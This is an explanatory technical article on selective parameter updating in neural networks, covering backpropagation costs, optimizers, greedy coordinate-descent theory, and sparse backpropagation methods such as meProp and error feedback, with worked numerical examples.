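# Selective parameter updates: using error signals to decide which parts of a neural network to train

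## How a network learns from its errors, and what an update costs

Selective parameter updating trains a neural network by changing only some of its parameters at each step. A neural network is a mathematical function, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in it. Most are weights, which multiply the data passing through the network. Training changes the parameters a little at a time until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. Normally each step is a full update, which changes every trainable parameter. A selective update may instead change whole layers, channels within a layer, or single weights. Engineers do this mostly to save computation or memory, and sometimes to preserve a trained model's existing abilities. Most rules for choosing which parameters to update use quantities that ordinary training already computes.

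### The forward and backward pass

A neural network is a sequence of layers. The most common kind is the linear layer, which multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a matrix of weights W to produce an output y = Wx. A simple nonlinear function between linear layers acts on each number separately; without it, the linear layers would be equivalent to a single matrix. The forward pass runs an input through all the layers in order. A loss function then measures the gap between the network's output and the target as a single number, which is smaller when the output is better. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used half the sum of the squared differences, which is the easiest loss to work with by hand.

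The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if only that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent updates every weight by subtracting η times its slope, where η is the learning rate, a small number that the engineer sets. Training is slow if η is too small, but the step overshoots if η is too large, because a slope describes the loss only near the current point.

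Backpropagation finds the slopes for all the weights in one sweep from the output back to the input, called the backward pass. Measuring them by nudging one weight at a time would take a separate forward pass for each weight, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights. A 1986 paper made backpropagation famous, but Seppo Linnainmaa had described the underlying method of differentiation in a 1970 master's thesis, and Paul Werbos had described its use for training networks in a 1974 dissertation.

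The sweep rests on two small calculations, repeated at each layer. Suppose it has reached the output of a linear layer, and write δ for the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. This is the layer's error signal, one slope per output number. The weight W_ij multiplies the input number x_j, adds the result to the output number y_i, and touches nothing else. Raising W_ij by a tiny amount ε therefore raises y_i by ε·x_j, and the loss by ε·x_j·δ_i. So

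∂L/∂W_ij = δ_i · x_j, or for the whole matrix, ∂L/∂W = δxᵀ.

The weight gradient is the error signal times the layer's input. It can be small because the error signal is small or because the input is small, and the gradient's size alone is not enough to identify the cause.

The other calculation moves the error signal down one layer. Each input x_j affects every output y_i through the weight W_ij, so the slope of the loss with respect to x_j is the sum of W_ij·δ_i over all i, or Wᵀδ for the whole input. The layer below produced x, so multiplying Wᵀδ by the slope of any nonlinear function in between gives that layer's error signal.

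### A chain of three weights

The smallest network that shows all this has three layers of one weight each and no nonlinearity: y = w3·w2·w1·x. It is a deep linear network, a type that theorists study because it is simple but reproduces some behaviour of nonlinear networks (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures*). In this example, x is 1, the weights (w1, w2, w3) are (2, 1, 0.5), and the target is 3.

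In the forward pass, layer 1 outputs 2, layer 2 outputs 2 and layer 3 outputs 1. The final output is 2 below the target of 3, so the loss is ½ · 2² = 2. In the backward pass, the error signal at layer 3 is 1 − 3 = −2. Multiplying it by w3 gives −1 at layer 2, and multiplying that by w2 gives −1 at layer 1. Multiplying each layer's error signal by its input (1, 2 and 2 for layers 1 to 3) gives weight gradients of −1 for w1, −2 for w2 and −4 for w3. All three gradients are negative, so each weight should increase.

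With a learning rate of 0.1, a full update moves the weights to (2.1, 1.2, 0.9). The output becomes 2.268 and the loss falls from 2 to about 0.27. Changing only w3 reduces the loss to 0.72, which is about three quarters of the full improvement from a third of the weights. Changing only w1 reduces it to about 1.90. Selective updating aims to get most of the improvement from a fraction of the weights, but the result depends heavily on which weights the rule picks.

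For small steps, the drop in loss is roughly the learning rate times the sum of the squared gradients. Here w1 contributes 0.1, w2 contributes 0.4 and w3 contributes 1.6. The total, 2.1, is more than the whole loss, so this step is too large for the estimate to be reliable. The actual drop is 1.73.

The chain also shows that the right learning rate depends on how many weights change. If the rate is raised to 0.25 and only w3 changes, w3 becomes 1.5, the output is exactly 3 and the loss is zero. A full update at the same rate overshoots to an output of about 5.06 and a loss of 2.13, which is worse than at the start. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, measured this effect in language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. These models are transformers, which are stacks of similar groups of layers called blocks, and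 the researchers trained only the last k blocks. The best learning rate fell roughly as 1/k. It fell only as 1/√k when they stored the weights in a 16-bit format without a more precise copy, because rounding then erases the smallest changes. Comparing a selective and a full update at the same learning rate may therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

### What one step costs

Training usually handles a batch of n examples together, so a layer's input X, output Y and error signal Δ are matrices with n columns. Each linear layer then needs three matrix products per step:

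1. The forward product, Y = WX.
2. The product that passes the error signal down, WᵀΔ.
3. The product that forms the weight gradient, ΔXᵀ.

Training a layer with d inputs and d outputs on n input vectors takes three matrix products, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each takes about n·d² multiplications, as Balzano and colleagues set out, so the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and the whole step about three times as much. The online guide *How To Scale Your Model* derives a well-known rule of thumb from this in its chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*. The forward pass uses two operations, a multiplication and an addition, on each weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), so training uses six. The rule leaves out the products a transformer uses to compare tokens with one another, which the guide estimates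 dominate only when the text is longer than about eight times the model's width.

The same count applies to convolutional layers, which slide a small set of weights across an image. *Activation Map Compression through Tensor Decomposition for Deep Learning* (2024) counts one convolution in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The first layer has nothing below it that needs an error signal, so Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that its backward pass takes only as much computation as its forward pass. With small batches and no heavy convolutions, the computation needed to change the weights is no longer negligible, and the group's estimated ratio of backward to forward computation for the other layers rises from two to three. A selective update saves computation only where it lets training skip one of these products or convolutions.

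Memory is often the tighter limit. The third product needs X, so each layer's input must stay in memory until the backward pass reaches that layer. For a 64-layer model of width 8,192 and a batch of 4 million tokens, *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that storing every intermediate result would take about 84 terabytes. In practice, engineers store only some of these results and recompute the rest, which saves memory but requires more computation. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) starts from the problems that storage grows with depth, width and batch size, and that the backward pass cannot begin until the forward pass ends.

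### Momentum and Adam

Few people train large networks with plain gradient descent. Rumelhart and colleagues already added momentum, which makes each weight's change the usual gradient step plus a fraction of its previous change (0.9 in one of their experiments), so that steps in a consistent direction grow larger. Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced Adam, which the *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts among the most common optimizers. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m of the gradient and v of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by η·m/√v, apart from a correction for the first steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all of a weight's gradients were a hundred times larger, m and √v would both grow a hundredfold and the step would stay the same. The step is close to η when the gradient keeps pointing the same way and shrinks when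 it keeps changing sign.

With Adam, a small gradient need not mean a small step. On its first step in the three-weight chain, Adam with η = 0.1 moves every weight by 0.1, although the gradients differ by up to a factor of four, and the loss falls to 1.30. Weights with larger gradients are still expected to reduce the loss more, but the differences are smaller, with expected contributions from w3, w2 and w1 in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, compared with 16 : 4 : 1 under plain gradient descent. Chen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model with Adam and found that its blocks contributed comparable amounts to the fall in loss, which Adam may partly explain.

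Momentum and Adam both carry information from one step to the next, which complicates selective updates. Momentum keeps moving a weight after its gradient drops to zero, so freezing a weight requires stopping the optimizer's update as well as the gradient. Adam also stores two running averages for each weight, which together take up twice as much memory as the weights.

### Residual connections, fine-tuning and LoRA

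Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by Wᵀ at each layer, so in a deep network the signal can shrink to almost nothing. A residual connection prevents much of this by adding a layer's input to its output, y = x + f(x). If f multiplies its input by 0.01, the layer below receives 1.01 times the error signal with the connection and only 0.01 times without it. Transformers have residual connections throughout. These connections also affect the size of the gradients. Quélennec, Hezbri and colleagues (2025), in *Study of Training Dynamics for Memory-Constrained Fine-Tuning*, report that the first layer of a residual block generally has a much larger gradient than the later layers in the same block. Part of the difference in gradient size between layers therefore comes from the architecture, regardless of the data.

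A residual connection also lets the backward pass go around a layer. A frozen layer keeps its weights fixed but still takes part in the forward pass, and normally the error signal still passes back through it. If the error signal instead travels back only along the residual connection, the frozen layer is also detached, and the layers below it get an approximate error signal.

Much of the work on selective updates concerns fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on new data. The starting weights are already good, so the necessary changes are often small, and unnecessary ones can damage something useful. A popular way to limit the changes is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves an original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the short side of B and A is 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead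 of about 16.8 million. One of the two thin matrices starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. LoRA sets which parameters are trainable before training starts, and a step that changes all the thin matrices is still a full update of those parameters.

### Six signals

Papers on selective updates use "error" and "gradient" loosely for several quantities. The output error is the difference between the network's output and the target, which is −2 in the chain. It describes the network as a whole, so it doesn't show which layer to change. The backward pass uses the output error to compute an error signal for each layer. The gradient norm is the length of a layer's weight gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The relative gradient norm divides the gradient norm by the length of the layer's weights, so a gradient of a given size counts for more in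 a layer with small weights. The values for the chain are as follows.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Input | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Error signal | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Gradient norm | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Relative gradient norm | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Loss after changing this weight alone (η = 0.1) | 1.90 | 1.62 | 0.72 |

Layers 1 and 2 have the same error signal, but layer 2 has twice the gradient norm because its input is twice as large. A rule based on error signals would score the two layers equally. The relative gradient norm (RGN) comes from Lee and colleagues (2022), who, according to Quélennec and colleagues, used it to predict which blocks to update in fine-tuning. Quélennec and colleagues' own score, also abbreviated RGN, divides the gradient norm by the memory an update would need.

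The other two signals are change over time and local prediction error, and neither measures the current gradient of the loss. Change over time is the difference between a layer now and the same layer at an earlier moment. One version, called velocity, measures how much a neuron's outputs on the same data have changed since the last check. A local prediction error is the difference between a layer's activity and the activity a neighbouring layer predicts for it. This error drives learning in predictive coding.

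The question of which parameters to update is older than deep learning. Coordinate descent methods change one variable or one group of variables at a time, so they need a rule for choosing which to change at each step. *A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (Shi, Tu and colleagues, 2017) describes choosing in rotation, at random or greedily. For neural networks there are five main approaches. Greedy selection updates the parts with the largest gradients, on the argument that the loss falls fastest there. A second approach updates the layers that are still changing and freezes those that have settled. Random selection draws parts with equal or unequal probabilities, which takes almost no computation and leaves no part out permanently. A fourth approach updates the parts where the local prediction error is large. The fifth updates everything, as most training runs do.

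## The argument for updating where the gradient is largest

The strongest theoretical case for greedy selection comes from coordinate descent, an older family of methods that change one variable or one block of variables at a time. A selective update is a step of block coordinate descent if we treat a network's weights as the variables and its layers as the blocks. Mathematicians have worked out how much a greedy choice gains over a random one for coordinate descent, under assumptions that deep networks only partly meet.

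### Gauss and Southwell

The standard greedy rule, the Gauss-Southwell rule, computes the function's slope in every variable and changes the variable with the steepest slope, whether that slope is upward or downward. It began as a way of solving linear equations. In a December 1823 letter to his former student Christian Ludwig Gerling, translated by George Forsythe as *Gauss to Gerling on Relaxation* (1951), Carl Friedrich Gauss worked through a surveying problem with four unknown corrections. He set all four to zero and noted each equation's residual, the amount by which it failed to hold. He then changed one unknown so that its own equation held (nearly, since he rounded), recalculated the residuals and chose again. Gauss recommended the procedure, which he said could be done "while half asleep". The largest residual fell from 22,156 to 26 in seven changes.

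Solving equations of this kind is the same as minimizing a quadratic function whose gradient is the list of residuals, so the largest residual is also the largest slope. Gauss instead picked the unknown that needed the largest correction, which is the residual divided by that unknown's coefficient in its own equation. The two criteria lead to different choices only at his sixth step, where c had the larger residual (114 against 111) but Gauss changed b because it needed the larger correction (about 1.6 against 0.7).

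*Iterative Methods for Linear Systems of Equations* (Saad, 2019) reports that Ludwig Seidel also advised treating the largest residuals first, in 1874, and that the engineer Richard Southwell made such methods popular in the 1930s and 1940s. A person can spot the largest number in a short column at a glance, but a computer has to scan for it, and going through the variables in a fixed order is easier to program. Southwell once told the mathematician David Young that any attempt to mechanize these methods would be a waste of time.

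### What one step guarantees

Write g_i for the slope in variable i. Suppose that moving any one variable by a distance d changes its slope by at most L·|d|. The constant L is a cap on how sharply the function curves along each variable, and a function with such a cap is called smooth. After a move of d in variable i, the function can then be no higher than a parabola:

f(new) ≤ f(old) + g_i·d + (L/2)·d².

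The right-hand side is smallest at d = −g_i/L, which is a gradient step with learning rate 1/L. Putting that value back in gives

f(new) ≤ f(old) − g_i²/(2L).

The step therefore lowers the function by at least g_i²/(2L), whichever variable it changes, so the guaranteed decrease is largest for the variable with the largest slope. In the three-weight chain, the gradients have sizes 1, 2 and 4, and their squares are 1, 4 and 16. In units of 1/(2L), the guaranteed decrease is 16 for the greedy step and averages 7 for a variable chosen uniformly at random. The largest of n squares is between 1 and n times their average, so greedy choice improves the guarantee for a single step by a factor between 1 and n.

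### Greedy choice against random choice over a whole run

For several years, the theory of whole runs showed no advantage for greedy choice. *Efficiency of coordinate descent methods on huge-scale optimization problems* (Nesterov, 2010; journal version 2012) analysed random choice for convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the line segment joining any two of their points. For both the random and greedy rules, the remaining gap to the minimum after k steps was at most about 2nLR²/k, where R is roughly the distance from the starting point to the minimum. Greedy choice looked pointless because it needs all n slopes at each step, while random choice needs only one.

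Nesterov also objected that anyone who has already computed the whole gradient might as well use all of it. In the example, the squares add up to 21, against 16 for the greedy step. But a full update achieves 21 only if the variables don't interact. When they do, the safe learning rate can fall as low as 1/(nL), which lowers the guarantee to 7, the same as for changing one random variable. Whether a greedy step beats a full step therefore depends on how strongly the variables interact.

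Nutini, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Coordinate Descent Converges Faster with the Gauss-Southwell Rule Than Random Selection*, started from a mismatch with practice. Where the two rules cost about the same per step, greedy choice usually won clearly. They traced the problem to one line of the older proof, which replaced the largest squared slope by the average, in effect turning the 16 into a 7. Their own proof avoids that line. It applies to strongly convex functions, which curve upwards by at least some amount μ everywhere. Each step multiplies the remaining gap by at most

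- 1 − μ/(nL) for random choice, on average;
- 1 − μ₁/L for greedy choice.

The constant μ₁ is also a minimum curvature, but it measures distance in the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute changes in all the variables. This distance suits a greedy rule because, when the total change is fixed, it is best to put all of it into the steepest variable. *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) explains that steepest descent in the 1-norm can therefore always move a single coordinate. Nutini and colleagues proved that μ₁ lies between μ/n and μ, so the guaranteed rate for greedy choice is never worse than that for random choice and can be up to n times better.

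The advantage vanishes when all the slopes are equal, because the largest squared slope then equals the average. The two rates are the same if the function also curves equally in every variable and the variables don't interact. Even then, the two methods make equal expected progress only on the first step. With three such variables and equal slopes, greedy choice reaches the minimum in three steps, whereas random choice leaves about 30% of the gap on average, because it sometimes picks a variable that is already at its minimum.

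Greedy choice helps most when a few variables need far more steps than the rest. Suppose there are 100 independent variables, 99 of them with curvature 100 and one with curvature 1. At a learning rate of 1/100, each of the 99 steep variables needs one step, and the flat one needs many more. Once the steep variables are finished, greedy choice works on the flat variable alone, while random choice wastes 99 steps out of 100 on average. Apart from logarithmic factors, *Glocal Smoothness* (2025) gives step counts of nL/μ for random choice and L/μ₁ for greedy choice, or 10,000 and about 200 here. The logarithm is larger for random choice because its step count holds only with a chosen probability, and the count rises as that probability approaches 1. If one variable is steep and 99 are flat, greedy choice gains only about 1%, since nearly every variable needs the same amount of work. A few large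 gradients at the start therefore don't establish that the work is concentrated enough for greedy choice to help much.

In the experiments of Nutini and colleagues, the greedy rule made substantially more progress per step than random choice on all four regression problems they generated. The gap was widest on a problem with 10,000 variables and a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. There, the greedy rule concentrated on the nonzero variables, while random choice mostly updated variables that were zero.

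### Taking curvature into account

A single constant L treats all variables as equally curved. If each variable has its own Lipschitz constant L_i and takes steps of size 1/L_i, the guaranteed decrease becomes g_i²/(2L_i), and the best choice is the variable with the largest |g_i|/√L_i. Nutini and colleagues named this the Gauss-Southwell-Lipschitz rule. Its guaranteed rate is at least as good as that of plain greedy choice and that of importance sampling, which draws variables at random with probabilities that depend on L_i. For a quadratic function, no other choice of a single variable lowers the function more in one step. Gauss divided the residual by the full curvature rather than its square root, so his rule favoured flat variables somewhat more than this one does.

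Accounting for curvature can change the ranking. In the three-weight chain, the curvatures along w1, w2 and w3 are 0.25, 1 and 4, so g²/L equals 4 for all three weights. Updating any one of them alone, with the ideal step size, could bring the loss to zero. w3 looked best only because all three shared a learning rate.

### Approximate scores and whole layers

Greedy selection doesn't need exact scores. If the chosen slope is always at least 90% of the largest, the term μ₁/L in the rate is multiplied by 0.9², or 0.81, and the method still converges. An error of fixed size is more dangerous because all the slopes shrink near the minimum, and eventually the error is larger than the differences between them. Nutini and colleagues warn that the method may then keep updating the same wrong variable and never converge, unless the errors shrink too.

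For networks, the relevant version of the Gauss-Southwell rule is the block version, which updates the block of parameters with the largest gradient norm. *Let's Make Block Coordinate Descent Go Fast* (Nutini, Laradji and Schmidt, 2017) extended the theory to this version. If the blocks are layers, the rule updates the layer with the largest gradient norm, and the loss is guaranteed to decrease by at least the square of that norm divided by 2L_b, where L_b is the layer's curvature constant.

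Because the norm adds up squares, larger layers tend to score higher. A layer with a million weights outscores one with a thousand, even if each gradient in the smaller layer is ten times larger. Dividing by L_b, as the block version of the Gauss-Southwell-Lipschitz rule does, can correct for part of this, since a bigger block often has a larger curvature constant. The rule can improve the guarantee by as much as the ratio between the largest and smallest L_b. If the constants are unknown, a program can start from a low guess for each block and double it whenever a step lowers the function by less than the formula guarantees.

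When the rule is applied to blocks instead of single variables, it no longer finds the best choice, even for a quadratic function. L_b is the worst curvature over all directions within the layer, so the rule can underestimate what an update would achieve. Nutini and colleagues fix this by replacing L_b with a matrix of curvatures, but for a layer with a million weights that matrix has a trillion entries.

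### Where deep networks break the assumptions

The loss of a deep network is not convex. Changing the signs of both w1 and w2 in the three-weight chain leaves the output and the loss of 2 unchanged. Halfway between the two settings, both weights are zero and the loss is 4.5, but a convex function could be no higher than 2 there. The rates with μ and μ₁ therefore don't apply. The 2017 paper proves a weaker result for smooth functions that need not be convex. Among the first k greedy steps, at least one reaches a point where even the largest block gradient is small, and the bound on its square shrinks as 1/k. That point need not be a good solution, and the result doesn't show that greedy choice is better than random choice. In *Leveraging Two Reference Functions in Block Bregman Proximal Gradient Descent* (2019), a study of non-convex problems, the greedy and random rules have the same progress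 bound, and the random rule is more efficient because the greedy rule must search every block.

Fixed curvature constants are also doubtful. Gruntkowska, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Drop-Muon*, apply block-descent theory to network layers and note that deep learning often violates the classical smoothness assumption. They instead let a layer's curvature grow with its gradient norm, as L⁰ + L¹·‖g‖, so a larger gradient requires a smaller step size. If both constants equal 1 in every layer, the guaranteed decreases for gradient norms of 1, 2 and 4 are in the ratio 1 : 2.7 : 6.4, compared with 1 : 4 : 16 under fixed curvature. The layer with the largest gradient still has the largest guaranteed decrease, but by a smaller margin. Even this assumption may not hold for a whole network. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, cautions that such conditions hold for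 individual loss functions and do not automatically extend to all of a deep network's parameters. The curvature-weighted rule also has a practical problem, because measured smoothness varies substantially between layers and during training, according to *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026).

Training also estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples instead of computing it exactly. On average, the squared norm of this noisy estimate is the true squared norm plus the variance of the noise, so a layer with a small but noisy gradient can outrank one with a larger true gradient. The noise doesn't fade as the true gradients shrink, so it resembles the fixed-size errors that can stop greedy choice from converging.

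The remaining assumption, that choosing greedily takes about as much computation as choosing at random, matters most when the goal is to save computation. It holds, for example, when each variable interacts with only a few others, because a program can then keep all the slopes in a structure that always has the largest on top and correct only a few entries after each step. Shi and colleagues call a problem "coordinate friendly" if updating one of s equal blocks takes about 1/s of the work of a full update. Backpropagation doesn't have this property, because the error signal reaches the first layer only after passing through all the others. Scoring every layer takes a complete forward and backward pass, which is most of the work of a full update. The method of Gruntkowska and colleagues draws a layer at random and updates everything from that layer to the output, since the backward pass has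 to cross those layers anyway.

Choosing blocks greedily can save time overall even when each choice takes a lot of computation. *FIRE* (2023), which describes an algorithm for extracting readable decision rules, needs the full gradient to pick each block, yet greedy selection drastically reduced its total computing time compared with taking the blocks in rotation. Whether the same happens in a neural network has to be measured. A probe can spread the computation over many steps, but its scores go out of date as training continues.

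### The estimate that survives

The small-step estimate from the three-weight chain holds for any differentiable loss, convex or not, and doesn't require knowing the curvature. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the estimated decrease in loss from updating a layer with gradient norm ‖g‖ is about η‖g‖². If all layers use the same learning rate, the layers with the largest gradient norms therefore have the largest estimated decreases at the next step.

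The approximation seems reasonably accurate in real networks. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) reports only small differences between estimates with and without the neglected curvature term, though in theory that term could dominate.

A more serious limit is that the formula η‖g‖² assumes each layer moves exactly against its own gradient. *LCA* (loss change allocation, 2019) multiplied each weight's actual movement by its gradient over the training set to divide the change in loss among the weights. On average over training, some entire layers moved in directions that raised the loss, even as the network as a whole improved. The paper's explanation is that these layers lag slightly behind the others. A gradient norm can't reveal such a layer, because its square is never negative and so the estimate never predicts that a layer will raise the loss.

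## Dropping small errors from the backward pass

Greedy selection of whole layers requires a complete backward pass to score the layers before any can be skipped. Sparse backpropagation instead selects what to update during the backward pass. At each layer, it keeps the few largest entries of the error signal, sets the others to zero, and computes only the part of the weight gradient that depends on the kept entries. *meProp* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2017) reported that small networks trained this way were as accurate as fully updated ones, although only 1 to 4% of the weights received a gradient at each step.

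### One step of meProp

Take a linear layer with two inputs and four outputs. Its input is x = (1, 2), the error signal at its output is δ = (0.1, −3, 0.2, 2), and k, the number of entries to keep, is 2. The forward pass runs as usual. The backward pass then has three steps:

1. Keep the two entries with the largest absolute values and zero the rest, which leaves (0, −3, 0, 2).
2. Multiply the truncated signal by the input to get the weight gradient. Row i of the weight matrix produces output i, so row 2 receives (−3, −6), row 4 receives (2, 4), and rows 1 and 3 receive nothing.
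3. Multiply the truncated signal by Wᵀ to get the signal for the layer below. Only rows 2 and 4 of W take part.

In a layer with m inputs and n outputs, keeping only the k largest entries of the output error reduces each of the two backward products from n·m multiplications to k·m. Keeping 5 of 500 entries, for example, cuts the multiplications to a hundredth. Finding the largest entries takes about n·log k operations, which is small compared with n·m in a wide layer. The forward product still takes n·m multiplications.

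The signal from step 3 usually has no zeros, because each kept row contributes to every entry. meProp therefore has to truncate again at every hidden layer.

Sun and colleagues left the optimizers unchanged, so Adam can still move a row that receives a zero gradient. Their figure of 1 to 4% is therefore the share of weights that receive a gradient at a given step, and the share that changes may be larger.

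### Results on small networks

Sun and colleagues tested three tasks: labelling words with their part of speech, working out the grammatical structure of sentences (parsing), and recognizing handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The tagger was an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word, and the other two networks were plain stacks of linear layers. All had hidden layers of 500 units. These are the results with Adam on a CPU:

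| Task | Entries kept | Accuracy, full update | Accuracy, meProp | Speed-up of backward matrix products | Speed-up of a whole pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 5 of 500 | 97.07% | 97.12% | 65× | 3.0× |
| Parsing | 20 of 500 | 89.84% | 90.01% | 19× | 2.9× |
| Digits | 20 of 500 | 97.82% | 98.01% | 21× | 3.1× |

The figures in the last column are much smaller than those in the column before it because meProp doesn't speed up the forward pass. They also don't account for how many passes over the training data are needed. The tagger reached its best score on held-out data after two passes with full updates and five with meProp, which reduces its overall speedup to about 1.2×. The parser needed fewer passes with meProp, 6 instead of 14.

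The speed-ups also depend on the software. Most of the CPU experiments ran on the group's own C# code, which did not use optimized matrix routines. On a GPU, the gain was small for narrow layers, since a forward pass with 512 hidden units took hardly longer than one with 64. But with 8,192 hidden units and 8 entries kept, the backward pass ran 11.8 times faster.

Two control experiments tested why the method worked. Keeping random entries gave lower accuracy than keeping the largest, so the size of an entry matters. A network with only 20 hidden units reached 95.77% on the digits, against 98.01% for meProp with 20 entries kept out of 500, so the task was not easy enough for a tiny network to do as well. Sun and colleagues suggested that leaving weakly relevant weights alone reduces overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training data. In *Training Simplification and Model Simplification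 for Deep Learning*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2017) extended the method by deleting units that rarely made it into the top k, which shrank the models about ninefold without loss of accuracy.

meProp worked less well on harder tasks. In *Sparse Weight Activation Training* (2020), an 18-layer image network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, still reached a good solution when meProp dropped 30% of the entries, but never exceeded 45% accuracy when it dropped half. *Dithered backprop* (2020), which rounds small entries at random so that the gradient stays correct on average, beat meProp at every level of sparsity on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. Both papers propose rival methods, but both attribute meProp's weaker results to the gradient distortion caused by cutting off small entries.

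### Why the errors build up

Training on small batches already makes the gradient noisy, but this does little lasting harm because a batch gradient equals the true gradient on average, so the errors largely cancel over many steps. The truncated gradient is biased, so its errors may not cancel. For example, if the first entry of the error signal is 0.1 on every batch, top-k selection zeroes it every time, and row 1 never gets the small, steady updates it should.

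*On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) shows that a single truncation that keeps the k largest of d entries discards at most a share 1 − k/d of the signal's squared length. It discards the most when all the entries are equally large. Keeping 20 of 500 entries can therefore discard up to 96% of the squared length and leave a signal pointing 78 degrees away from the true one. Truncation discards far less when a few entries dominate. In the example above, it removes 0.05 of a squared length of 13.05, or 0.4%, and turns the signal by about 3.5 degrees.

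The truncated signal becomes less accurate when it moves down a layer. Suppose the four rows of W are (1, 4), (0.5, 1), (−1, 2) and (1, 1). The true signal for the layer below is Wᵀδ = (0.4, −0.2), but the truncated one is (0.5, −1), so the angle between them has grown from 3.5 degrees to 37. In the second entry, the two kept errors contribute −3 and 2, which mostly cancel, while the two dropped ones would have added 0.8 because they pass through large weights.

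The layer below truncates this distorted signal again. In a ten-layer network, the last layer's gradient has been truncated once and the first layer's ten times. Some weight matrices shrink the truncation error as it passes through them, but the procedure does not correct it.

*Memorized Sparse Backpropagation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves convergence in the simplest setting, a strongly convex loss with minimum curvature μ and maximum curvature L. The proof requires the angle between the estimated and true gradients to stay below 90° − arccos√(μ/L), which is 5.7° when L is 100 times μ. The paper also proves that, for a plain stack of linear layers and a large enough dataset, keeping some fraction of the entries makes the angle as small as desired. The theorem doesn't specify the fraction, which could be 4% or 90%.

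### Adding back what was dropped

Zhang and colleagues' remedy gives each layer a memory m, a list of numbers as long as its error signal, which starts at zero. At every step, the layer computes

g = top_k(δ + m)

m ← γ·(δ + m − g)

and uses g in place of the truncated signal, both for its weight gradient and for the signal it passes down. Whatever g leaves out goes into the memory, scaled by a factor γ between 0 and 1, and counts towards the next selection.

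If the error signal in the example stayed at (0.1, −3, 0.2, 2) and γ were 1, the third entry would grow by 0.2 per step, overtake the fourth at the eleventh step with a value of 2.2, and reach the weights. With γ at 0.8, which Zhang and colleagues used for two of their main tasks, old contributions fade and the third entry levels off at 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1, so it would never be selected while the fourth stayed at 2. The fading memory helps entries close to the threshold, but persistently small ones can still be dropped at every step.

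The memory is also inexact. A weight gradient is the error signal times the input, but the formula multiplies the stored error from earlier examples by the current input instead of the inputs from those examples.

It still worked well in the experiments. On the digits, accuracy was 97.86% with full updates. Keeping 4% of the entries gave 97.84% with plain truncation and 98.23% with the memory, and the backward pass ran about ten times faster in both cases. The memory's benefit is clearest under extreme truncation. In a network with 5,000 hidden units, keeping only 0.1% of the entries lowered accuracy from 98.10% to 96.19%, and the memory brought it back to 97.71%. At 0.2%, the memory recovered all the lost accuracy. Plain truncation also made results less repeatable, with a standard deviation in accuracy over 20 runs nearly 1.7 times that of full updates.

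The idea of storing what was dropped comes from training on several machines at once. There each machine computes a complete gradient on its own data, and the slow part is sending the gradients to the others, so each machine sends only its largest entries. Error feedback keeps the remainder. In the version in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (2019), with learning rate η and memory e, each step computes

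p = η·g + e, Δ = top_k(p), e ← p − Δ

and subtracts Δ from the weights. Adding up these equations over a whole run shows why it works: the total change in the weights equals η times the sum of all the gradients, except for whatever is still in the memory at the end. Every entry is eventually applied, though late. As long as the memory stays bounded, which the paper proves, the shortfall doesn't grow with the length of training. *Sparsified SGD with Memory* (2018) had already proved that top-k selection with a memory converges at the same rate as ordinary training on small batches. The 2019 result says how long the early penalty can last. If the compression is guaranteed to keep a share s of the squared length, the penalty becomes negligible after about 1/s² steps, or on the order of 10,000 steps for a guaranteed share of 1%.

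These guarantees don't carry over to sparse backpropagation. Gradient compression truncates the gradient once, after an exact backward pass, so its errors don't propagate from layer to layer. This also means it saves communication but no backward computation.

Error feedback has its own drawbacks. According to *Regularized Top-k* (2025), holding an entry back and releasing it later amounts to taking that step with a larger learning rate. *SCAPE* (2026), a paper on training large language models, notes that the memory of held-back entries takes as much space as the gradient itself, usually in full 32-bit precision. Finding the largest entries among a billion is also slow. *Prof-K* (2026) replaced the standard search with a faster one that returns exactly the same entries. This alone made each step 1.38 times faster when fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 XL with 0.1% of the gradient kept,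 so the search had been taking more than a quarter of the time.

### Adjusting k, and dropping padding

With a fixed k, a layer keeps the same number of entries however much it still has to learn. *Advancing On-Device Neural Network Training with TinyPropv2* (Rüb, Sikora and Mueller-Gritschneder, 2024) varies k instead, aiming to train networks on microcontrollers, the tiny processors inside appliances and sensors. For each layer, the method adds up the absolute values of the error signal and compares the total with a maximum for that layer. The share of entries kept rises with the total, from a lower to an upper bound set by the user. With bounds of 10% and 50%, for instance, a total at half its maximum gives 30%. A damping factor lowers the share further for layers closer to the input, whose signal has already been truncated the most times.

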